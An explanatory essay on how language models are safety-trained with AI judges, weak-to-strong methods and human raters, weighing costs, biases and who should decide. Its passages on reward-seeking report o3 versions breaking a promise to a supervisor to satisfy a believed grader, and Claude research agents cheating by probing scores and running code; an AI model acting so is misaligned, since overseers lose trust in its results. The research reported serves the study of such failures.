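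Today's AI judges probably do better than these, which date from 2024 or earlier. But the people in the tests were raters, students and policy researchers, so the results can't show whether a judge would agree with a doctor about an overdose or with a native Swahili speaker about an insult. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

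An AI judge's overall accuracy can also be high even when its accuracy in one language is poor. If a test is 95% English and 5% Swahili, a judge that is right 95% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Swahili still scores 93% overall. A developer has to test each language and type of harm separately, with enough examples of each, and has to find people who can supply the correct answers.

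### Biases that every label shares

An AI judge makes fewer random mistakes than human raters, but it can repeat the same mistake across a whole dataset. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. This understates the bias of human raters, who share a preference for confident text, but it explains why buying more labels from the same judge may not help.

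Some biases in AI ratings are easy to correct. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their large AI judge chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest judge did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the results from both orders removes most of the effect but doubles the price of each rating.

AI judges' bias toward certain styles is harder to correct. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used ChatGPT to judge answers to mostly Chinese prompts. People preferred the trained model's answers to the old ones more often, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. ChatGPT had favored detailed, attractive answers over correct ones. It agreed with human checkers on 78% of open questions but only 56% of math problems and 48% of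 multiple-choice questions.

Satisfaction fell by only 11 answers, or 4.58% of the 240 test prompts. The team fixed the problem by giving the judge the correct answers and having it check those first, which raised its accuracy to about 80% on both kinds of problem. Satisfaction then rose to 5 answers, or 2.08 points, above its starting level. Safety questions often have no answer key, so this fix would help more with a false claim about drug doses than with an insulting joke.

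Judges may also favor their own responses over those of other models, as language models did in research that Lambert cites. If a developer uses one model both to write answers and to judge them, training could exaggerate that model's existing habits. Using judges from several companies should help, though less if those models learned the same habits from similar training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used judges that included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers. Lambert thinks developers rarely need to build a special judge, because the leading models already get extensive training in judging.

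An error that an AI judge repeats across its ratings is easier to fix than scattered errors, because a developer can correct it everywhere by changing the instructions and running the judge again. But someone has to notice the error first, and a test that uses the same judge will tend to miss it. Mu and colleagues recognized this risk in their own automatic tests, so they added a manual check.

AI feedback can still depend on human ratings if the judge learned from them. Constitutional AI partly depended on them in this way, because the model that criticized its own answers had been trained on human helpfulness labels. This is less true of Lee and colleagues' judge, which had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning. A developer that needed human ratings to train a judge can then use it to label millions of answers without buying more ratings. This doesn't settle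 whether the judge can usefully label the work of a more capable model.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model trained to get high scores may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developer intended. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell from that behavior which one the model learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart.

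Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignored the grader's preferences, its two copies would either behave alike or each do what its documents said the leadership preferred.

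| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because it might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. On 14 programming tests, where the documents described conflicting preferences on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no mention of a grader, behavior changed comparatively little.

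This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader rewards. It doesn't show that the released o3 would break promises this often, because these versions had no safety training and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The training also focused on capabilities, not on safety ratings from an AI judge. But a model trained on such ratings could also learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of a safety rule instead of following the rule itself.

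Going back to human raters wouldn't solve this. Anthropic's early assistants learned to be evasive because raters rewarded evasive answers, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Besides, in ordinary RLHF the model is trained against a reward model whether the labels came from people or from an AI judge.

Training on more examples may not help either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that does what the developer intended, so training can't penalize the guessing. A developer is more likely to catch such a model with a test whose grader the model can't predict.

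## Training strong models on weaker judgments

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from a less capable judge's labels and ideally becomes more accurate than those labels. Unlike training with an AI judge, which replaces the person making comparisons, this method can still use a human judge, though that person may need less skill.

Suppose the household chemicals job called for chemists. At $250 an hour and four minutes a label, one label on each of the 5,000 comparisons would cost about $83,000, compared with $5,000 from general raters at $1 a label. If a model could learn to judge like a chemist from the general raters' labels, the developer would still buy human labels but could do without the chemists. It might also need only one rater per comparison instead of three, since the model would correct some of the raters' mistakes.

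A very capable model might write a million lines of code, and no rater could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had no such model to experiment on, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) they used a small model in place of the human raters and a large one in place of the future model.

### The OpenAI experiment

The experiment had three steps:

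1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model, called the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with perfect teaching.

The researchers then calculated how much of the difference between the small model and the ceiling the student had made up:

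performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, the score is (72 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.4. This means that training on the weak labels closed 40% of the gap in accuracy between the small model and the ceiling model. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than the small model, and a score of 1 means that training on correct labels would not have improved the student further.

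All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest in its initial training. The models had to answer 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, and find the best move in chess puzzles. A third kind of task used the human comparisons with which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
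|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Preference reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, with the preferences removed |

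Preference reward modeling is the closest of the three to what rating providers sell, and it had the worst results. If a small model scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, a student that recovered half the gap would score 75%, while one that recovered a tenth would score 63%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They listed the difference between the language and reward modeling results as an open question and didn't report safety comparisons separately.

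The remedies also worked best on the language questions. There, the researchers encouraged the student to keep its own answer even when the label contradicted it. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modeling, the extra training on conversations added 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment brought total recovery to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers needed correct labels to find that moment. A developer with enough correct labels would have less reason to train on weak ones.

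The team also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot, so they couldn't see whether reinforcement learning would exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes.

### Why a student can beat its labels

Part of the explanation is averaging. Suppose a quarter of the labels in the chemicals job are wrong, and the mistakes are scattered at random. About three in four labels are then right for any kind of question, so a student trained to predict the labels does best by giving the right answer every time. With enough examples, it can get close to 100% accuracy from labels that are only 75% accurate.

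Now suppose that a quarter of the comparisons involve bleach and the raters have misread the bleach rule. The labels are still 75% accurate overall, but every bleach label is wrong in the same way. The student can learn "warnings about bleach are unsafe" as easily as any true rule, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

Burns and colleagues tested random and predictable mistakes on a set of science questions. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the student could easily predict the teacher's mistakes, the student hardly improved on the teacher. In an extreme version with other language questions, they wrote the teacher's answer into every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. This reduced the share of the gap recovered from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method.

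Large models trained on a smaller model's labels usually outperform the smaller model, even though its mistakes aren't random. The researchers explain this by pointing to how much the large model already learned in its first stage of training. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to bring out that knowledge, so a few wrong ones may not matter. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically for reward models.

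A small model's mistakes may also be hard for a large model to reproduce. In the OpenAI experiment, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. They still copied some, and when the student was much more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell.

Human mistakes may be easier to copy than a weak model's. Large models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are likely to be good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. If raters consistently favor confident-sounding answers, a student model could pick that up quickly. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore be too optimistic about human teachers. They suggest testing this by having people with a third grader's abilities supervise the strongest models. The later experiments described below used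 only models as weak teachers.

The large models may also have read discussions of similar questions during training, which would make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. To test this, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, to label photographs for a newer model that had learned from images without labels and so had never seen the answers. The newer model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that ceiling.

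A developer could also ask ordinary raters to label only the questions they can answer correctly, and hope that the model learns to handle the hard ones. Burns and colleagues got mixed results with this approach. Models trained on easy chess puzzles did well on average but were no better at the hardest puzzles than before. On language questions, training on the easiest 30% or 50%, as ranked by GPT-4, worked very well. The researchers caution that GPT-4's rankings may be a poor measure of difficulty, since it tended to rate longer questions as harder.

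### Tests on safety comparisons

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to train several newer ones, then tested them on data that differed from the training data. Ordinary training recovered 30% of the gap for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 17% for a Llama model with 8 billion, and 3% for a Llama model with 1 billion. A new method that combined three weak teachers raised the smaller Llama model's figure to 16% but made almost no difference to the Qwen model's.

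In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used judgments much closer to what a provider sells. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, including Anthropic's early data and PKU-SafeRLHF. The teachers had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion. On harmlessness comparisons from the same dataset as the training data, students trained on the teachers' labels were on average only about 0.1 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the dataset's own labels.

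The share of the gap recovered is less impressive than it sounds, because the teachers were already almost as accurate as the ceiling models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, a small Qwen teacher scored 87.97%, its student 88.79% and the ceiling model 88.05%. The student gained 0.82 points on a gap of 0.08, so by the formula it recovered more than ten times the gap. When the gap is this small, random variation can produce almost any figure, and the accuracies themselves are more informative.

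The students did much worse on other datasets. The following Llama models all learned from PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons:

| Model | Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF | Accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small teacher | 85.9% | 61.6% |
| Large student, weak labels | 90.8% | 64.2% |
| Large model, the dataset's own labels | 89.3% | 64.9% |

A large model trained directly on Anthropic's labels scored 72.5% on Anthropic's comparisons, 8.3 points higher than the student. The student would still have fallen 7.7 points short if it had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels, so the weak labels accounted for less than one point of the gap. Across all six datasets, students scored about 6.4 points lower on unfamiliar data than large models trained directly on that data. The change of dataset accounted for 5.2 of those points and the weak labels for 1.2.

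A developer in this position would gain more from buying comparisons that match its own prompts and guidelines than from hiring better raters for the old comparisons. Le and colleagues can't say which difference between the datasets mattered most, because the prompts, writing style and instructions to raters all vary. Some of the "errors" may reflect different opinions about what counts as harmless. The researchers also found that penalizing the student for straying too far from its original internal representations cut the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points, but did little to reduce the larger loss from changing datasets.

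*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also used harmlessness comparisons, with GPT-2 and Pythia models. All these models are far smaller than a current chatbot, and a model that judges prepared comparisons accurately may still behave unsafely. But the results suggest that weak labels are a smaller obstacle to learning safety preferences than the OpenAI experiment implied, at least when the teacher isn't much weaker than the student.

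### More labels or better ones

Buying more labels can do harm if their mistakes are systematic, because a student with unlimited weak labels would eventually learn to reproduce its teacher exactly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a related result for simple image-processing networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training. The paper also reports that training for too long can then make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds conditions under which a student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, and others under which a large enough student keeps benefiting from more labels. These proofs concern much simpler systems than chatbots, so a developer can't use them to work out how many labels to order.

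Choosing among the labels may be more useful. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than models trained on correct ones, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin training when new questions differ from the old ones. It proposes learning from a model's internal activity which weak labels to trust. A provider could offer a cruder version by recording how sure each rater was, though this would help only if the confident raters were usually right.

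### AI systems that look for better methods

In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 propose methods for training a strong model on a weaker model's judgments, test them and share the results. The weaker model, the teacher, had half a billion parameters, and the stronger model, the student, had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

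Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude models recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which was quite simple, recovered 68% by training the student on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then more cautiously on all of them.

The 97% figure probably overstates the best method's performance, because the models could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so partly tuned their methods to the test. Some models also cheated. They found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up, and on a programming task they ran the code instead of learning from the teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

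Results on new tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's project summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming without any redesign. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in programming. The team also tried a method that had recovered 78% on the chat task, this time training Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system and comparisons about helpfulness. Accuracy improved by half a point, which could have been chance.

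None of the three tasks was specifically about safety. A similar search on safety ratings would also need trusted labels for scoring, even if the student never saw them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) did target safety, but not by weak-to-strong training. Its AI researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards). Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and could beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Weak-to-strong methods for safety may therefore improve faster than people alone could improve them.

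### Giving the rater an assistant

A developer can also try to make the weak judge stronger. In assisted rating, a model helps a person judge, for example by pointing out possible mistakes, but the person still makes the decision.

OpenAI trained models to critique code to help human reviewers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that these critics found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

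An assistant can save people time by showing them only the problems it has found. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, people reviewed only the records of AI agents' work in which at least one judge had flagged an error. They didn't have to search the other records, but they couldn't find errors there that every judge had missed.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI assistance improved human ratings at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited through Prolific, who weren't chosen for their fact-checking skill, judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Accuracy is one part of safety, but judging it doesn't involve deciding what a chatbot should refuse. The assistance came from an AI system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its own verdict and confidence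 level.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging its 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 difficult sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority answer from unaided people. The researchers chose the cutoff for "difficult" using the same sentences they tested on, so the combined scores may be slightly too high.

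When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better than unaided raters if the AI was right but significantly worse if it was wrong. When they saw only search results and quotations, they were right 79.3% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they did about as well as unaided raters.

The team also tried a simple debate, in which the AI argued both for and against a sentence's accuracy and a person decided between the two arguments. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% without help, a difference that could be chance. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that the two arguments gave raters a lot to read. In earlier experiments they review, debate helped when the debating models had information the judge lacked.

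Combining people with the AI cut the hours of rating by about three quarters, even though each rating took longer. Unaided raters judged about 25 sentences an hour from the full set. With quotations to read, they judged about 15 of the harder sentences an hour. At 5.5 ratings a sentence, the full set would take about 420 hours and the 280 harder sentences about 105. The researchers didn't time the same sentences with and without help, so some or all of the slowdown may come from the sentences being harder.

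People without special training judged the sentences, but the method still relied on skilled people at other stages. A group trained in fact-checking had supplied the correct answers, with three people checking each sentence. Another skilled group had written the examples that taught the AI to check facts and had compared its outputs. A developer that copied this arrangement would buy fewer ordinary ratings but would first have to pay for expert ones.

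In a later round with the same pool of raters, the assistant no longer helped. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the search results and quotations made no clear difference. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the earlier rise to 91.3%, because people from previous rounds could take part again. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right, but accuracy on the difficult sentences didn't clearly improve. A provider that keeps the same people on a job may therefore gain more from their experience than from a bonus or a fixed set of AI tools.

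## What human raters may still be needed for

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training both let a developer buy fewer human labels. Whether it could manage with none depends on what "necessary" means, and people who argue about human feedback use the word in at least three senses:

- **Training fails without human ratings.** A model trained without them turns out unsafe or useless.
- **Ratings are worth their cost.** Training works without them, but a developer that buys them gets a better model, or a better-tested one, for its money.
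- **People ought to have a say.** Even if ratings did nothing for quality, a company shouldn't decide alone how a widely used chatbot behaves.

Whether safety training needs human ratings, whether the ratings are worth buying, and whether the public should help write the rules are separate questions. Mu and colleagues' rule-based training worked fairly well without bulk safety ratings, but the ratings might still have been worth buying, since they led to fewer unsafe answers. Neither result is evidence about whether the public should help write the rules. Even if it should, that doesn't mean developers need to hire raters, because a law or a vote would also give people a say.

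### Three roles for a rater

It also matters what the rater is there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority:

| Role | What the rater supplies | Typical question | If the developer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The developer's own judgment, applied to more cases | Which answer fits company policy? | It can overrule the rater |
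| Evidence | Information about facts or about people's opinions | Is this dose correct? Would most people find this offensive? | It has a reason to reconsider |
| Authority | A decision the rater has standing to make | Should the chatbot be able to say this? | It should normally accept the decision |

The rater may click the same button in all three cases. Coyne puts InstructGPT mainly under extension, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters for agreement with themselves. He puts Anthropic's early assistant under evidence, because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement.

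This affects how to interpret the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. The raters did poorly if their job was to apply the researchers' judgment to more cases, but some of the disagreement may have been the information Anthropic was paying for if they were supposed to tell the researchers something new.

Raters often can't tell which role they have. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could be judged by the company's standards, the rater's own or the public's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters agree so little, which is plausible, but he doesn't test it. He recommends a separate rating job for each quality, with raters and checks chosen for it.

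### Applying the developer's rules

Extension is the easiest task for an AI judge to take over. The right answer is whatever the developer would have said, so the developer can write down its policy, give it to the judge and correct any label it disagrees with. The developer doesn't need anyone outside the company to confirm that the judge applied the policy correctly. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand, which would take one researcher about 35 hours at four minutes per answer.

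The best argument for keeping human raters is that developers haven't decided what they want in every case. InstructGPT's raters used a shared chat room to ask the researchers about unclear cases. In the household chemicals example, only the raters' disagreement exposed the gap in the bleach rule. An AI judge might have filled that gap without anyone noticing.

Vague rules have a similar effect. Coyne points out that when an AI judge applies a principle from a constitution, it relies on how its training text uses the words. A developer that writes only "avoid harm" therefore gets judgments closer to the common usage of "harm" than to the developer's own opinion.

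A developer can deal with much of a policy's ambiguity without human raters. It can make the rule more specific, check where several AI judges disagree, or have a judge list cases the policy doesn't settle. But judges trained on similar text may all miss the same ambiguity, so a small pilot with people is still a sensible precaution, and it takes much less work than having them rate every comparison.

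### Facts and opinions

Raters who supply evidence are harder to replace, and how much harder depends on what the evidence is about. Coyne's example of a factual question is whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. The developer's staff know no more about this than the raters do, so the developer should want raters with medical knowledge.

An AI judge may know more pharmacology than a general rater, and in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the AI alone beat the majority vote of ordinary raters. But someone still has to find out how often the AI judge is wrong. Checking its judgment of a drug dose requires an expert or a reliable reference. Its judgment of computer code may be checked by running the program, without any rater's opinion.

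Opinions are different, because the developer wants to know what people think. An AI judge can only predict whether Kenyans find a joke insulting, since the answer depends on Kenyans themselves and can change.

The prediction might still be more accurate than a few ratings. Suppose half of a country's adults would find the joke insulting. If a developer asks five adults at random, the share who say so will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. The developer would need to ask about 25 people to match a judge whose predictions are typically off by 10 points. But the developer can't know how far off the judge typically is until it has asked enough people about enough jokes, and it has to ask again as opinions shift.

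The developer has to decide whose preferences to aim for before it collects ratings, and it can't settle that question by collecting more of them. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including the average preference, a particular group's, each user's own, and a compromise designed to hold up across groups.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

Human labels can also help developers find an AI judge's biases. AI judges have systematic biases, which *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still found in strong models from 2025. A developer can correct for these by having people rate only some of the outputs.

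Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers break the safety policy. An AI judge reads 100,000 answers and flags 12%. People then check a random 500 of them and find violations in 10%. The judge had flagged 13% of the same 500, so on average the human labels were 3 points lower than the judge's. The developer applies that difference to the full set:

corrected estimate = AI average on all answers + average (human label − AI label) on the checked sample

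This gives 12% − 3%, or 9%. It is lower than the 10% people found because the 500 answers happened to include a slightly higher share of flagged ones than the full set.

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that its estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, though a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. They also prove that, with large samples, the method is more precise than an older correction from medical testing, which estimates how often the judge misses violations and how often it raises false alarms. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results and tests it on a live product.

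How many human labels the judge saves depends on how much the human and AI labels differ. When AI labels are plentiful, the share of human labels still needed for the same precision is:

Var(human − AI) / Var(human)

Var means variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. In this example, a violation counts as 1 and a safe answer as 0, and the AI judge is wrong on 5% of answers, with as many missed violations as false alarms. The human label minus the AI label is then 0 for 95% of answers, 1 for 2.5% and −1 for 2.5%, so the variance of the difference is 0.05. The variance of the human labels alone is the share of violations times the share of safe answers. If 10% of answers are violations, that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the ratio of the two variances is 0.05 / 0.09, or 56%. If half are violations, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%.

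For a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of one percentage point, the numbers are:

| Share of answers that are violations | Human labels without an AI judge | Human labels with one | Share still needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 900 | 500 | 56% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |

The developer needs 500 labels in both cases because only the judge's mistakes matter once the developer has plenty of AI labels. A refined version of the method gives AI labels less weight when they are less informative, which lowers the two percentages slightly, to 48% and 19%.

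The savings can disappear when violations are rare, as the most serious ones usually are. Suppose only 1% of answers are violations and the judge is still wrong on 5% of answers, missing half of the violations and raising many false alarms. Compared with ignoring the judge, the simple correction would then need nearly five times as many human labels, and the refined version would need 96% as many. A developer could reduce this to about 71% at best by having humans check a larger share of the flagged answers and weighting the results to compensate.

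On the other hand, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of answers, so the same 500 labels would do for ten million answers. But the developer would learn little from them about a language or a type of harm that barely appears in the sample. Checking each of 15 types of harm in each of 20 languages to the same precision would take 300 samples of 500 labels, or 150,000 labels in total. Most developers would probably accept rougher estimates for many of these combinations.

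A developer also has to repeat the check when the model changes. Liu and colleagues explain that training against a reward model can push a language model towards answers that were rare or absent in the data people rated. The reward model may be unreliable on those answers, and so may an AI judge.

The corrected estimate is an average, so it can't show which of the judge's labels are wrong. It is therefore more useful for testing a finished model than for cleaning up training data. However, Liu and colleagues mention recent work that trains models on many AI labels and a few human ones, with mathematical guarantees. They also note that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

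Human scores are needed to tell whether an LLM judge's preference for long answers is a bias or reflects their quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that marking down long answers helps when length is unrelated to quality. But in a set of summaries whose human scores rose with length, this correction lowered the judge's success rate at picking the best ones from 52% to 43%. That test covered only 20 articles.

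### When the human labels are wrong

The corrected estimate treats human labels as the truth. Suppose 10% of answers are violations and the AI judge is perfect, but the raters are wrong 10% of the time at random. The raters catch 90% of the violations, which is 9% of all answers, and wrongly flag 10% of the safe answers, which is another 9%. They report violations in 18% of answers, so the method changes the judge's accurate 10% to 18%.

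Random mistakes don't cancel out here as they can in reward model training, because there are nine times as many safe answers as violations to mislabel. With a majority vote of three independent raters per answer, the result would be about 12%, though the vote wouldn't remove biases the raters share. A developer that uses human labels to check a judge should therefore spend its money on labeling a small set accurately before enlarging it.

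The method also assumes that the checked answers are a random sample. If people check only the answers the judge was unsure about, as in the routing schemes described earlier, the average difference will usually be larger than for ordinary answers. The developer then has to adjust for how it chose the answers.

Questions of opinion may have no correct answer. The average human rating is then an estimate of what some group thinks, and its accuracy depends on how well the sample represents that group. Coyne argues that a developer studying public opinion shouldn't screen raters by their agreement with each other or with its own answer key, since either test would remove people whose opinions belong in the average.

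### Who has the standing to decide

Coyne's example of a question for authority is whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to discuss it. Although who won is a matter of fact, whether the chatbot should discuss it is a political choice, and he thinks developers should seek binding public input on such choices.

A single hired rater has no such authority. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

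Hired raters rarely meet either condition. InstructGPT's raters were mostly young graduates who had passed OpenAI's screening. Prolific comes closer, with around 200,000 active participants from more than 40 countries, and offers samples it calls globally representative. But its participants signed up to do online studies, and customers can select them by personality. Jemma White, Prolific's chief operating officer, says traits such as resilience matter in safety work because some people cope better than others with disturbing material. Selecting for resilience makes sense for such unpleasant work, but it is a poor way to find people who represent the public.

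Even a perfectly balanced panel would be only advisory if the developer could ignore it. Coyne warns of what he calls responsibility laundering, in which a company presents its raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public but keeps control by choosing the raters and writing their instructions. The company would then appear to share the blame for decisions it had made itself.

In Collective Constitutional AI (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues tried to involve the public more directly by having people outside the company choose the principles in a model's constitution. According to Coyne, the outside group is legitimate because it is representative, or for a similar reason, and an AI judge then applies its principles to the model's answers.

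| | Ordinary hired raters | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People who suit the job | A group chosen to represent the public |
| What they decide | Which of two answers is better | Which principles the model should follow |
| Who labels the answers | The raters | An AI judge |

If the public can have its say by choosing the principles, the developer has less need to buy ratings. It still needs to recruit a good sample of people once in a while, perhaps through a panel such as Prolific's, but it doesn't need them to compare thousands of answers.

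The best reply is that much of the power lies in applying the principles. Two people can agree that a chatbot should respect religious beliefs but disagree about a particular joke, and under Collective Constitutional AI the judge decides between them. To have real control, people would have to see some cases. A randomly chosen jury could review a sample of the judge's closest decisions, with the power to overturn them. Coyne says people accept a jury's verdict partly because the jury is likely to be right and partly because its members were chosen at random.

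An earlier project called jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) does this only in part. It trains a model to predict how each rater would label an item, then lets the developer choose which groups of raters count and in what proportions, so minority opinions can carry weight instead of disappearing in the average. But the developer still chooses the jury, and its decisions come from predicted labels rather than from people rating the item.

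The best argument for giving an AI judge authority is that people can delegate decisions, as governments do to independent agencies. A public that had chosen its principles might reasonably prefer a judge that applied them consistently over human raters who didn't. But the judge's authority would come entirely from the people who had granted it, and it would have none on questions they had never considered, even if it could accurately predict what they would approve.

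There is also a case against giving authority to anyone outside the company. Coyne accepts that a developer may choose its own chatbot's tone, much as other owners make choices about their products. He adds that when a developer keeps a decision, it is clear who is responsible for any harm. Both arguments are stronger for decisions about style than for decisions about elections.

### What the providers argue

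Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, has argued that AI will keep needing human teachers. He has a financial interest in this view, since much of Surge AI's revenue presumably depends on developers sharing it. Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon* puts that revenue at more than $1 billion in a year.

In December 2025, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, the host asked Edwin Chen whether human raters would eventually become unnecessary. Chen replied that this wouldn't happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, because until then models almost by definition have more to learn. He thought AGI was a decade or more away.

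The argument has a gap, because a model could have more to learn without having to learn it from raters. Edwin Chen himself described training a model on a simulated finance job and rewarding it if one cell of a spreadsheet contained the right profit figure. A program can grade that task, though an expert designs it.

His timeline has also become less reassuring for raters. In a June interview with Every (2026), he said it seemed AI would soon be able to do almost anything people can. He could imagine it doing the average engineer's work or winning a Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, within five years. He may not have changed his mind, since he used a different test of AGI in December. But if raters are needed only until AGI, they could have about five years left by the June test.

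Edwin Chen's argument about quality is better. A careless judge of an eight-line poem about the moon checks only that it is a poem, has eight lines and mentions the moon, but Chen wants people who can tell whether it is any good. He says Surge AI's raters check the code and work through the equations, while visitors to a public leaderboard spend two seconds on each answer and vote for the one with more emojis and bold text. He also told Every that some models had learned to put a metaphor in every sentence, probably because a scoring system had rewarded literary language.

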